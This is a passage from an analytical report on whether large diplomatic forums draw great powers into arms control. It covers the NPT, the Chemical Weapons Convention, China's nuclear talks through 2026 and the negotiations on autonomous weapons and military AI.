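The committee sent the treaty to the General Assembly, which took it up in April. Timerbaev says Moscow wanted a quick session because states without nuclear weapons planned to meet on their own that summer and might have made approval harder. The Americans worried that the treaty would not get a majority, and they lobbied Brazil, Israel, Italy and South Africa, among others.

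The co-chairs made a few more concessions during the session, mostly on nuclear energy. A French diplomatic report, summarised by the Wilson Center, called these changes "more apparent than real" and said they gave delegations under heavy superpower pressure a pretext to agree. France had its own reasons to belittle the treaty, but the weak article on disarmament supports its view. In a large forum, states can also raise demands unrelated to the weapons. The report found the most stubborn resistance among African states, which wanted American concessions over South Africa's control of what is now Namibia.

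On 12 June 1968 the UN General Assembly approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France, India, Brazil and Argentina were among those that abstained (UN General Assembly, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968). About sixty governments signed the treaty on 1 July, the day it opened for signature, and it entered into force in March 1970.

West Germany mattered most to Moscow. Andrei Gromyko, by then Soviet foreign minister, told his colleagues that the treaty would be worthwhile only if West Germany joined, and that it could hardly stay out if the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were all in favour. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975. Pressure on this reluctant state seems to have worked, but much of it came from the treaty's founders, above all the United States, which protected West Germany, rather than from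 the size of the majority in the UN General Assembly.

### Chemical weapons: two forums at once

Talks on chemical weapons ran for years in both a small forum and a large one. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to prepare a joint proposal for the Geneva conference. Their working group developed several ideas that later went into the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, the Indian body that implements the treaty. These included controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons and "challenge inspections", which a member can demand at a site it suspects. But the superpowers' talks lapsed in 1980 without a treaty.

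The conference in Geneva set up its own working group that year. In April 1984, American vice-president George H. W. Bush presented the conference with a complete draft treaty. The Soviet Union dismissed the draft at once, but it became the basis of the "rolling text", which negotiators revised as they agreed on each part. The Federation of American Scientists records that the superpowers resumed their direct talks alongside the conference two months later.

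Inspection was again the hardest problem, but this time the Soviet Union changed its position. One American negotiator told ADST that in a private meeting of experts, his Soviet counterpart offered to accept surprise inspections, and he thought the man was joking. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister publicly accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal.

The superpowers then tried out parts of the future treaty on each other. Under a memorandum signed in Wyoming in September 1989, each would tell the other the amounts, types and locations of its chemical weapons. They would then check the figures through visits and inspections. Neither could publish the other's data without permission, which made it easier to disclose secrets to a rival than to forty governments. The memorandum used the definitions in the Geneva draft, so the exchange also tested whether that draft would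 work.

In June 1990 they signed an accord to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The text, in U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1990), required each side to:

- begin destroying its weapons by the end of 1992;
- destroy at least half of them by the end of 1999;
- keep no more than 5,000 tons after 2002;
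- let the other side's inspectors stay at its destruction plants.

The accord never entered into force. It probably mattered most as a signal that the two largest owners of chemical weapons were ready to give them up. It was also only one cause of the breakthrough. The OPCW, which enforces the convention, lists it alongside better superpower relations, Iraq's chemical attack on Halabja in 1988 and fears of chemical warfare during the Gulf War (OPCW 2020).

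### The large forum produced the stricter text

The 1990 accord also set out a plan for the future convention that suited the two superpowers. Each would keep up to 500 tons of chemical weapons until a conference in the convention's eighth year decided whether enough states had joined for both to destroy what remained. That decision would need the agreement of the states that had openly declared chemical weapons and joined early, which in practice gave the superpowers a veto.

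By 1992 the United States had given up this demand, and the convention required every member to destroy all its chemical weapons. The Geneva text required deeper cuts than the two powers had proposed, although critics of large forums would expect the opposite. American policy changed after the Gulf War, so the other delegations were not solely responsible for the change.

Other governments also wanted something in return for joining. Several Arab states linked chemical disarmament to nuclear disarmament. Many developing countries cared mainly about buying chemicals for industry, and in August 1992 a group of Western suppliers promised to review their export restrictions for members that complied with the convention. NACWC thinks this promise was probably the key to broad support. As an Indian government body, it may overrate the demands of developing countries, but the superpowers could not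 have settled the dispute over exports by themselves, since many of the buyers and sellers were in other countries. The convention also made states responsible for chemical weapons they had abandoned abroad, which mattered to China because Japan had left large quantities there in the Second World War.

The Conference on Disarmament adopted the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus on 3 September 1992. In January 1993, 130 states signed it within two days, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Great powers gave up more under this treaty than under any other covered here. Some doubts about compliance remained, as Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

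### France, China and the other outsiders

The NPT can reasonably be described as the product of talks among a few powers that were then opened to other states. That description fits the agreement on chemical weapons less closely. The approach has a mixed record of bringing in reluctant great powers.

| Treaty | Who settled the central terms | What others could change before it opened | Permanent members that stayed out at first |
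|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Nothing | France and China, which never joined |
| NPT | United States, Soviet Union | Most articles, if both co-chairs agreed | France and China, until 1992 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mostly the United States and Soviet Union on inspections; the full conference on the rest | Any article, since adoption needed consensus | None |

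In the table, great powers seem to join the agreements they help write. Timerbaev partly supports this. He says France and China rejected the NPT mainly because they saw it as a nuclear "duopoly" of the superpowers. The Soviet foreign ministry knew in 1966 that China would call the treaty proof of collusion with Washington, but decided that the treaty's benefits outweighed this.

But France left its seat on the Eighteen-Nation Committee empty, so an invitation was not enough. Beijing had no seat because the government in Taipei represented China at the UN until 1971. The terms also differed. France and China were still building their nuclear arsenals in the 1960s, whereas China said in the 1990s that it had no chemical weapons left to destroy.

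The NPT did little to persuade the other determined outsiders. India objected that the treaty let the nuclear powers go on making weapons. In Geneva it had asked for the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, and in 1974 it set off a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. Pakistan and Israel voted for the treaty in 1968 but have never joined, and both later had nuclear weapons. More than 180 other states have joined, though most had no bomb programme to give up.

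The founders of the partial test ban could accept France's and China's refusal to join because the Soviet Union and the United States had by far the largest arsenals, so the treaty was still useful to them. A treaty meant to limit French or Chinese weapons would not have worked without the country concerned.

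## Has a change of format brought China into nuclear talks since 2019?

By 2019 the United States wanted a treaty that would limit Chinese weapons. It has since sought talks with China in groups of two, three and five governments. China has taken part in all three formats, but it has not publicly agreed in any of them to negotiate a limit on its warheads.

### The American demand for three-way talks

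In April 2019 President Trump reportedly ordered officials to plan new talks with Russia and China, according to Brookings' *Russia's shifting views of multilateral nuclear arms control with China*. The talks would cover more than the deployed long-range weapons that New START limited. That July, China declined an invitation to discuss the idea with American and Russian diplomats in Geneva.

*What's in it for China?* (Perkovich, 2019) reports a well-informed Beijing nuclear expert's view that New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads made little sense for China, which kept no warheads on its land-based missiles in peacetime. Even in wartime, the expert said, China could use only about 100 of those missiles, 20 bombers and 48 submarine-launched weapons. Counting one warhead for each, an equal ceiling would have let China expand this force about ninefold, while a lower ceiling for China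 would have formalized its inferiority in a treaty.

The expert still thought China should attend. China could promise to stay below 600 warheads if the United States and Russia reduced theirs to that number, and their refusal would show the world that they were the ones blocking disarmament. He doubted that Chinese leaders would try this, because they feared that one concession would bring more demands. Perkovich had asked around in Washington and found no sign that anyone had decided what to offer China in return.

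Chinese officials gave the same reason in public. In July 2020 Fu Cong, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said that if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, China "would be happy to participate the next day". He added that he knew this would not happen. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the State Department nevertheless welcomed "China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations" and promised to invite China again.

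China had already stayed away from American-Russian talks in Vienna that June. The American delegation put out empty chairs with Chinese flags to draw attention to China's absence.

The empty chairs were an attempt to draw criticism of China for refusing to attend, but observers had little reason to blame it. China's arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and New START was due to expire within months unless Trump extended it. Fu called the pressure on China a "ploy to divert attention" from that decision. Russia did not join in the criticism.

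### Russia stops asking for a wider format

Russia had itself argued since 2011 that any cuts after New START should involve other nuclear powers. In May 2016 its foreign ministry said they should include "first of all Washington's allies in NATO", which meant Britain and France.

Russia dropped this position on China just as Trump took it up. In November 2019 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that making China's participation a precondition was "an open provocation". A few months later he said Russia would be pleased if China changed its mind but would not try to convince it. Brookings thinks Moscow privately wanted China included, since Russia keeps a large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons partly out of concern about China's conventional forces. But Moscow did not want to annoy an increasingly important partner.

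Three-party talks are therefore poorly suited to isolating a country that refuses to join, because at most two other governments can disapprove. In this case, one of the two had announced that it respected China's decision.

Adding Britain and France would bring in two more governments with a reason to refuse. In early 2020 Britain, France and China each had 300 warheads or fewer, so all three could say that the largest arsenals should shrink first. By January 2026 China had about 620, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates reported in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. In a five-way negotiation, Britain and France could now argue that China should reduce its arsenal before they reduce theirs.

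### Five powers in place of three

Several analysts still thought the P5 was the most promising format. RAND's *Negotiating with Great Powers on Nuclear Arms* (2020), by three former American officials, argued that China would find talks among the P5 easier than facing the two nuclear superpowers alone. Fu had said that China was prepared to discuss disarmament within the UN Security Council. The former officials also thought China might want to look cooperative because its repression in Hong Kong and Xinjiang and its early handling of Covid-19 had damaged its reputation.

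They proposed starting with small steps. Russia already had separate agreements with the United States and China to give notice of long-range missile launches, and the five states could merge and extend these. The five could also hold mock inspections, so that Chinese officials would get used to verification before anyone asked them to accept it.

Hiim and Trøan (2021), in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*, warned that American pressure for two- or three-way talks could backfire, because Chinese leaders would find it politically difficult to give in. They thought China would find a P5 initiative harder to ignore, since its strategists have long worried that isolation in disarmament talks could harm the country's image.

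These are two different reasons for choosing the P5. RAND mainly expected China to feel less outnumbered there, whereas Hiim and Trøan expected it to feel more exposed. The P5 process fits RAND's reason much better. Its members meet infrequently, sometimes sending deputy ministers and sometimes only technical experts, and they meet in private, so few outsiders would learn that China had refused something.

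Hiim and Trøan's own research also gives reason to doubt that a new format would be enough. They studied a decade of Chinese writing on arms control and found that many strategists regard it as a trap that would lock in American superiority. These strategists see American missile defence, which already worried the Chinese army in 1996, as the biggest threat to China's ability to retaliate. Hiim and Trøan concluded that Washington might have to negotiate over missile defence, conventional precision weapons and space to get China interested. Washington could make that offer in talks between two countries or five, and without it China's objection would be the same in either format.

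China responded differently to two formats in 2019. It hosted a P5 conference in Beijing in January but refused to go to Geneva in July. However, officials in the P5 process mostly explain their nuclear doctrines, while the American plan for three-way talks was meant to end in limits. The best-known product of the P5 process, the January 2022 statement against nuclear war, did not oblige China to change its forces. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by its director, Daryl Kimball, says the process has produced no tangible arms control results since it began in 2010.

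### One meeting in November 2023

In 2021 China was reportedly unwilling to hold even two-way arms control talks with the United States, but it held one such meeting in November 2023. No neutral sponsor had taken over and no other states took part, so a larger forum cannot have caused the change.

China then chose not to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. It was withholding talks the United States wanted in order to punish it over a different dispute, and its decision had nothing to do with the size of the arsenals or the number of delegations. The United States had done much the same to Russia, breaking off a dialogue on strategic stability after three meetings when Russia invaded Ukraine.

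Talks in a larger group may be slightly better protected from this kind of dispute than direct talks. If China boycotted the P5 process over Taiwan, it would also be snubbing Britain, France and Russia, which had no part in the American decision.

### Public refusals and private meetings in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its central limits while Russia and the United States worked out a new framework, but Trump turned him down, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. The treaty's expiry weakened the American case against Beijing, because it left all three countries without treaty limits on their long-range forces, when previously only China had none.

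American officials soon held preparatory meetings with Russia and China in Washington, then met their delegations separately in Geneva later that month. A senior American official told reporters that the Geneva talks were "a little bit more substantive". The official called bringing the discussions to the P5 "the next logical, natural step" but left other formats open, according to TRT World.

During the same period China's ambassador, Shen Jian, told the Conference on Disarmament that it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks. He was answering Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, who had attacked China's "rapid and opaque" build-up there. China restated its refusal before the whole conference but met the Americans privately in the same city. Under the isolation argument, China should have been more accommodating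 in the public forum.

France, which chaired the P5 process in 2026, tried to put harder topics on its agenda. On 27 April its foreign minister told the NPT's review conference that the five should discuss halting the production of fissile material for weapons, bringing the test ban into force and holding a future dialogue on strategic stability. On 1 May, France, Britain and the United States also proposed P5 talks on better ways to detect nuclear tests.

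A halt to fissile material production would have been a useful test, because China had resisted it at the 2022 review conference. The five nuclear-weapon states met in New York in the week of 5 October, alongside the General Assembly's disarmament committee. No government described what they discussed, and the public knows of the meeting only because diplomats spoke anonymously to the Arms Control Association, which reported it in *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If China rejected the French proposal there, it did so without public embarrassment.

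The United States and China also held quiet talks on the sidelines of larger gatherings. American officials told the Wall Street Journal in September that these talks covered China's growing arsenal and the alleged test of June 2020. CNN reported in October that China had proposed letting each country visit the other's weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this. Multilateral meetings were useful mainly because they brought the diplomats to the same place, so neither government had to announce a summit or explain a special trip.

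Meanwhile, public diplomacy at the UN was going badly. On 8 October Yeaw repeated the testing allegation at an event open to other delegations, and several diplomats called the presentation "confrontational". The Arms Control Association thought this left the prospects for five-way talks on test monitoring "murky".

A week later Trump said in an interview that he was discussing denuclearisation with Russia and China. The Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning replied on 16 October that asking China to join disarmament talks "at this stage" was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应无核化* (2026). She added that the international community broadly agreed that America had a special responsibility to disarm.

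The same day, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the UN committee that the country with the largest arsenal should make real cuts, according to Thế giới & Việt Nam's *Trung Quốc kêu gọi cộng đồng quốc tế chung tay*. A large forum like this can help China refuse nuclear talks, because many governments without nuclear weapons want the United States and Russia to disarm further, and China can present its refusal as support for their demand.

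### Three leaders in Shenzhen

Five weeks later, on 19 November, Xi Jinping hosted Putin and Trump in Shenzhen for a meeting of about 80 minutes, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. It was the first three-way meeting between the leaders of these countries.

Their joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern UN reform, fuel supplies and limits on international courts. The fourth repeats the P5's 2022 statement against nuclear war and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but sets no limits, timetable or list of topics.

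Kimball points out that the five powers went further in January 2022, when they also declared a desire to work towards disarmament and a world without nuclear weapons. The three-way text was weaker, although critics of large forums would expect a smaller group to achieve more. The comparison is not quite fair, because relations between Russia and the West were worse in 2026 than before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

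| When | Who was to meet | Main subject | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 and June 2020 | China, Russia, United States | A path to limits on all three arsenals | Stayed away |
| Since 2010, most recently October 2026 | P5 | Nuclear doctrines and risks | Took part |
| November 2023 | China, United States | Arms control in general | Took part once |
| February 2026 | China, United States | Nuclear weapons after New START | Took part |
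| Later in 2026 | China, United States | China's build-up and the alleged test | Took part quietly |
| November 2026 | China, Russia, United States | A declaration and a promise of dialogue | Hosted |

A meeting's subject predicts China's attendance better than its format does. China twice stayed out of three-way talks meant to produce limits, but later hosted a three-way meeting that set no limits. It also took part in two-way and five-way meetings where it could listen, explain its policy or complain.

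Nobody has publicly offered China a specific limit in a larger forum after the other nuclear powers had accepted it, so that approach remains untested. China faced a similar situation in the 1996 test ban talks, and it signed the treaty after the others had given up their exceptions.

### Has China softened its position?

At Shenzhen, Xi called for nuclear weapons to be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), he left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, a Chinese account of the meeting, does not mention the condition either. It reports that Xi asked for regular high-level exchanges and ways to manage crises.

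Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, writes that China still insists on large American and Russian cuts first. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) says that Beijing still refuses three-way talks and would prefer an agreement not to use nuclear weapons first. It also traces Xi's call for the total destruction of nuclear weapons to a phrase that President Jiang Zemin used in 1999.

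Neither report quotes a Chinese official repeating the condition after the summit. Both seem to be based on the assumption that the long-standing position continues, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. Xi's silence is also weak evidence, since a host giving short opening remarks has an obvious reason not to criticize his guests' arsenals. Mao had said five weeks earlier that joining disarmament talks was impossible, and a government reversing such a clear statement would probably do so more openly.

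Trump's account suggests that China's terms have changed. In 2020 Fu demanded that the Americans come down to China's level. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop its build-up, the Chinese asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. The United States had 5,042 warheads in January 2026, so a cut of 2,000 would leave it with about five times as many as China.

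If Trump reported this accurately, China has replaced an impossible demand with one that negotiators could bargain over. But he is the only source, and he is often imprecise about numbers. He also said deep cuts would be hard for him.

### Why China came to Shenzhen

Fear of isolation is a poor explanation for the summit. China was under little pressure from other countries to hold a three-way meeting, and several American allies were uneasy about it. On 23 November, a journalist from the Turkish agency Anadolu asked whether a regular "G3" would weaken international organisations by excluding other countries. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China treats all countries as equals and practises "true multilateralism", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026* (2026). A government that mainly feared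 the disapproval of smaller states would have had a reason to avoid such a meeting.

The difference in arsenal size is a better explanation of what China refused. Chinese officials gave it as their reason in 2019, in 2020 and twice in 2026, to very different audiences. The United States had about 13 times as many warheads as China in early 2020 and about eight times as many in January 2026, on a count that also includes retired American warheads. China's public objection barely changed as the gap narrowed. Its leaders may be waiting until the arsenals are much closer to equal, or they may be using the numbers to avoid talks they wouldn't want at any ratio.

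The gap was also the same in both months, so it cannot explain why China turned down talks in October and promised a dialogue in November. The simplest explanation is that Trump asked for much less in Shenzhen. He apparently insisted on putting nuclear weapons on the agenda, and he wanted a diplomatic success after his party lost control of Congress. Xi could give him one without accepting any restriction.

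Xi also had other reasons to keep Trump friendly. The trade truce between their countries was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and Trump had held off on tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. A vague promise on nuclear risks was a way to protect these more important interests while giving up little, and two governments can make that kind of bargain without involving others.

The prestige of hosting probably mattered too. Before the summit, Mao Ning called it "of groundbreaking significance" and recalled that the three countries had fought side by side in the Second World War, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). In the declaration, the Russian and American presidents thanked China for holding the meeting. China received the other two as equals in Shenzhen and helped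 to write the text, whereas in 2020 the United States had put a Chinese flag on an empty chair at talks that others had designed. This fits the theory that rising powers join when a forum recognises their status, though such recognition gives China little reason to accept limits after the summit.

The Korea Times reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised that the three governments would stay in touch at working level. China dropped its earlier talks with Washington at that stage, after November 2023. On the day of the summit, Xi met Trump separately and warned him that mishandling Taiwan could cause major setbacks in their relations. The dispute over Taiwan ended the last attempt at talks and could easily end this one.

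## Have large forums drawn the great powers into rules on military AI?

Governments have discussed roughly the same question about autonomous weapons in several forums since 2014, so these talks are a better test of forum choice than China's nuclear talks, where the terms changed along with the format. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a drone is not an autonomous weapon if a distant operator chooses each target, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. The general laws of war apply to all autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

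The United States, Russia and China have all taken part in the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons, where each can block any decision. None of them has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where Russia has opposed every resolution on these weapons since 2023 and the United States has opposed the last two.

### Expert talks under a consensus rule

The CCW's parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. All five permanent members of the Security Council already belonged to the convention, so nobody had to persuade them to join.

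By the review conference of December 2021, a majority of the convention's 125 parties wanted curbs on these weapons, but the United States and Russia did not. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reported that the conference ended with only a vague statement. The conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Human Rights Watch (2024), which co-founded the campaign for a treaty, says the United States, Russia, India and Israel repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate one.

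In a 2023 decision, the parties to the CCW asked the group of experts for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let diplomats draft the rules before deciding whether they would be binding. The Government of the Netherlands, whose ambassador chaired the group, noted that this was the group's first three-year mandate.

The December 2025 version of the chair's running draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to its opening note, no part of the text has consensus until all of it does, so a government could reopen a settled paragraph because it disliked a later one.

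Reaching Critical Will (2025) counted 42 governments that said they were ready to negotiate in September 2025. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, counted more than 70. These included 66 of the convention's 128 parties, which would have been a bare majority if the convention made decisions by vote.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only after American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that the delegates removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. Few other provisions in a text of this kind would have constrained armies' use of these weapons as much. Although the two governments were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine, they were aligned in these talks, much as the superpowers had been in the 1970s.

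In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not reflect all the experts' progress, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties start negotiating a legally binding instrument, and RBC-Ukraine, relaying The Guardian, reports that they wanted it finished within a year. Campaigners had requested something similar. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

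About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Its procedural objections forced the president to cancel some formal meetings, and the parties talked informally to get around its veto. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. Russia had used the same tactic at the CCW's annual meeting in 2024. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president to protest the exclusion of several states that are not parties to the convention.

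The United States proposed five more years of talks, aimed at voluntary guidelines. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept, while the Russians had obstructed the talks in bad faith. Both countries opposed a binding treaty, but the United States attracted less blame because Russia was doing the blocking.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Reports disagree about France and Germany:

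- Before the conference, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), an NPR report, counted both among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.
- Politico reported that France wanted a "hybrid document" with some binding parts, and that Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.
- The Guardian put both among the states that wanted a non-binding agreement.

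These accounts may describe different aspects of the same positions, or the two governments may have changed their positions during the week. The CCW doesn't hold roll-call votes, which would have settled the question.

China's position sounded much friendlier. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, also relaying The Guardian, lists China among the states that expressed support or readiness for a new protocol. It is hard to know how much this meant. China's earlier proposals would have banned only weapons that are lethal, kill indiscriminately, can change their own behaviour by learning and cannot be influenced or stopped by a human after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would hardly have restricted China. Russia's opposition also meant that China did not have to show whether it would accept a broader ban.

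Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria wanted binding rules but softened their positions in the final hours of the Geneva talks because they feared leaving with nothing, according to a Brazilian diplomat who spoke to Politico. The approaching deadline put pressure on the majority, not on the holdout as the isolation argument predicts, because a collapse would have hurt the governments that wanted an agreement far more than those that did not.

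They could have refused, as supporters of the cluster munitions ban did in 2011 when they rejected a weak protocol. But those governments already had a strong treaty to protect, while the only alternative on autonomous weapons was the expert talks, whose mandate was ending.

### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, announced a compromise early on Saturday morning. According to Yeni Şafak, he said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

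The change of verb matters less than it might seem. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate called for a convention, whereas the Geneva decision, according to Politico, does not mention a legally binding instrument.

The new CCW mandate goes slightly further than earlier ones. After 2021 the experts had to elaborate "possible measures", and after 2023 they had to formulate "elements of an instrument". Now they have to elaborate the instrument itself, but after five years the parties still have not decided whether it will be binding.

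The mandate covers 2027 and 2028. Anews says the planned instrument would address how to apply and implement international humanitarian law, the law of conduct in war, for autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. This wording suits governments that think existing law is enough, since an instrument that restated that law in more detail could satisfy it. Thöni described the work more ambitiously, saying it would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

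In 2028 the experts will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or take some other legal form. They work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too. If the experts agreed on a protocol, the parties would still have to adopt it, also by consensus.

The path to a binding instrument is "still open", as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The procedural disputes also kept the conference from its ordinary job of reviewing the convention and its existing protocols. A diplomat from a country that supported new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

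### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. The full Assembly votes again a few weeks later.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions | For | Against | Abstained |
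| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstentions | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions | For | Against | Did not vote against |
| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions | Against | Against | Did not vote against |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against | Still to vote when the CCW met | Against | Against | Did not vote against |

Small changes in these totals mean little. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the increase between the two 2024 votes to five states, including Botswana and Grenada, that voted yes only the second time. Support has stayed roughly level for four years.

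The resolutions have become more demanding. The first stressed that states urgently needed to address the problem. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that the second arranged informal talks in New York in 2025 that were open to non-governmental organisations. The third called on the CCW to complete its text with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026 the First Committee called for negotiations on rules. The Red Cross cited that vote when it urged governments to "find a way to deliver" on the call by 163 states.

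Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the 2026 text, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey did not vote against it, but a month later the EU diplomats counted all four among those resisting binding rules in Geneva. The figure of 163 therefore tends to overstate support for a treaty, because a government can let a recommendation pass in New York while working against a binding text in Geneva.

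The United States did the opposite of what the isolation argument predicts. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. A year later the United States joined them, despite the still overwhelming majority and the embarrassment of voting with those countries. It also changed its vote on a broader resolution about AI in the military. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation said this text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The obvious cause is the change of president in January 2025. American policy on landmines has followed elections in much the same way.

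Russia never changed its vote. In 2023 its delegate argued that the resolution would undermine the CCW, according to the United Nations record. Russia may sincerely think weapons experts in Geneva are better qualified than the General Assembly, but it also has a veto in the CCW. The veto is the more convincing explanation, because Russia kept the CCW from meeting formally in November 2026, which a government anxious to protect it would hardly have done.

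China's record is the most encouraging of the three for supporters of the Assembly. It abstained in 2023 and has not voted against any of the later texts, even after the United States began opposing them. It was also not among the nine states that voted against a December 2025 resolution on human control of AI in nuclear command systems, although Russia, the United States, Britain and France all were. China may value the contrast with Washington, as it apparently did when it joined the Arms Trade Treaty. None of these resolutions requires China to change its weapons or disclose anything about them.

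### Voluntary texts on military AI

Governments have also written non-binding texts on the wider military use of AI, from intelligence analysis to logistics. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. States that objected to these texts could decline to endorse them but could not veto them.

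The United States launched a separate political declaration at the Hague summit and published a revised version that November. It calls on governments to test military AI properly, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The February draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out.

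| Text | States endorsing | Permanent Security Council members endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Britain, China, France, United States |
| US political declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Britain, France, United States |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Britain, France, United States |
| Principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | Britain, France |

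Russia endorsed none of them. Because of the war in Ukraine, the hosts of the first two summits had not invited it, so its absence is not evidence of how it would have responded to pressure there.

China endorsed only the first and vaguest text, the Hague call to action, whose main requests were that governments keep talking and develop national strategies. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 governments publicly supported it, but China, which sent a delegation to Seoul, did not. Two months later, Xi accepted a similar principle about nuclear weapons in a private meeting with President Biden. The change of forum may not explain the different outcome, because the blueprint contained much else that China may have disliked.

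The A Coruña summit put very little pressure on countries to endorse its principles on military AI. Only 35 of the about 85 countries that attended did so, and the United States and China were among the majority that declined. The American refusal was more surprising than the Chinese one, because Washington had promoted very similar commitments three years earlier. Like those commitments, the principles were not binding, so the United States cannot have been objecting only to a treaty.

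The United States found the political declaration easier to accept because it wrote the text. That made the declaration unattractive to China, which would have had to endorse its rival's description of responsible behaviour. A neutral sponsor might have removed that problem, but the summ
hosts, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, were all American allies, and China did not endorse the documents from the second and third summits either.

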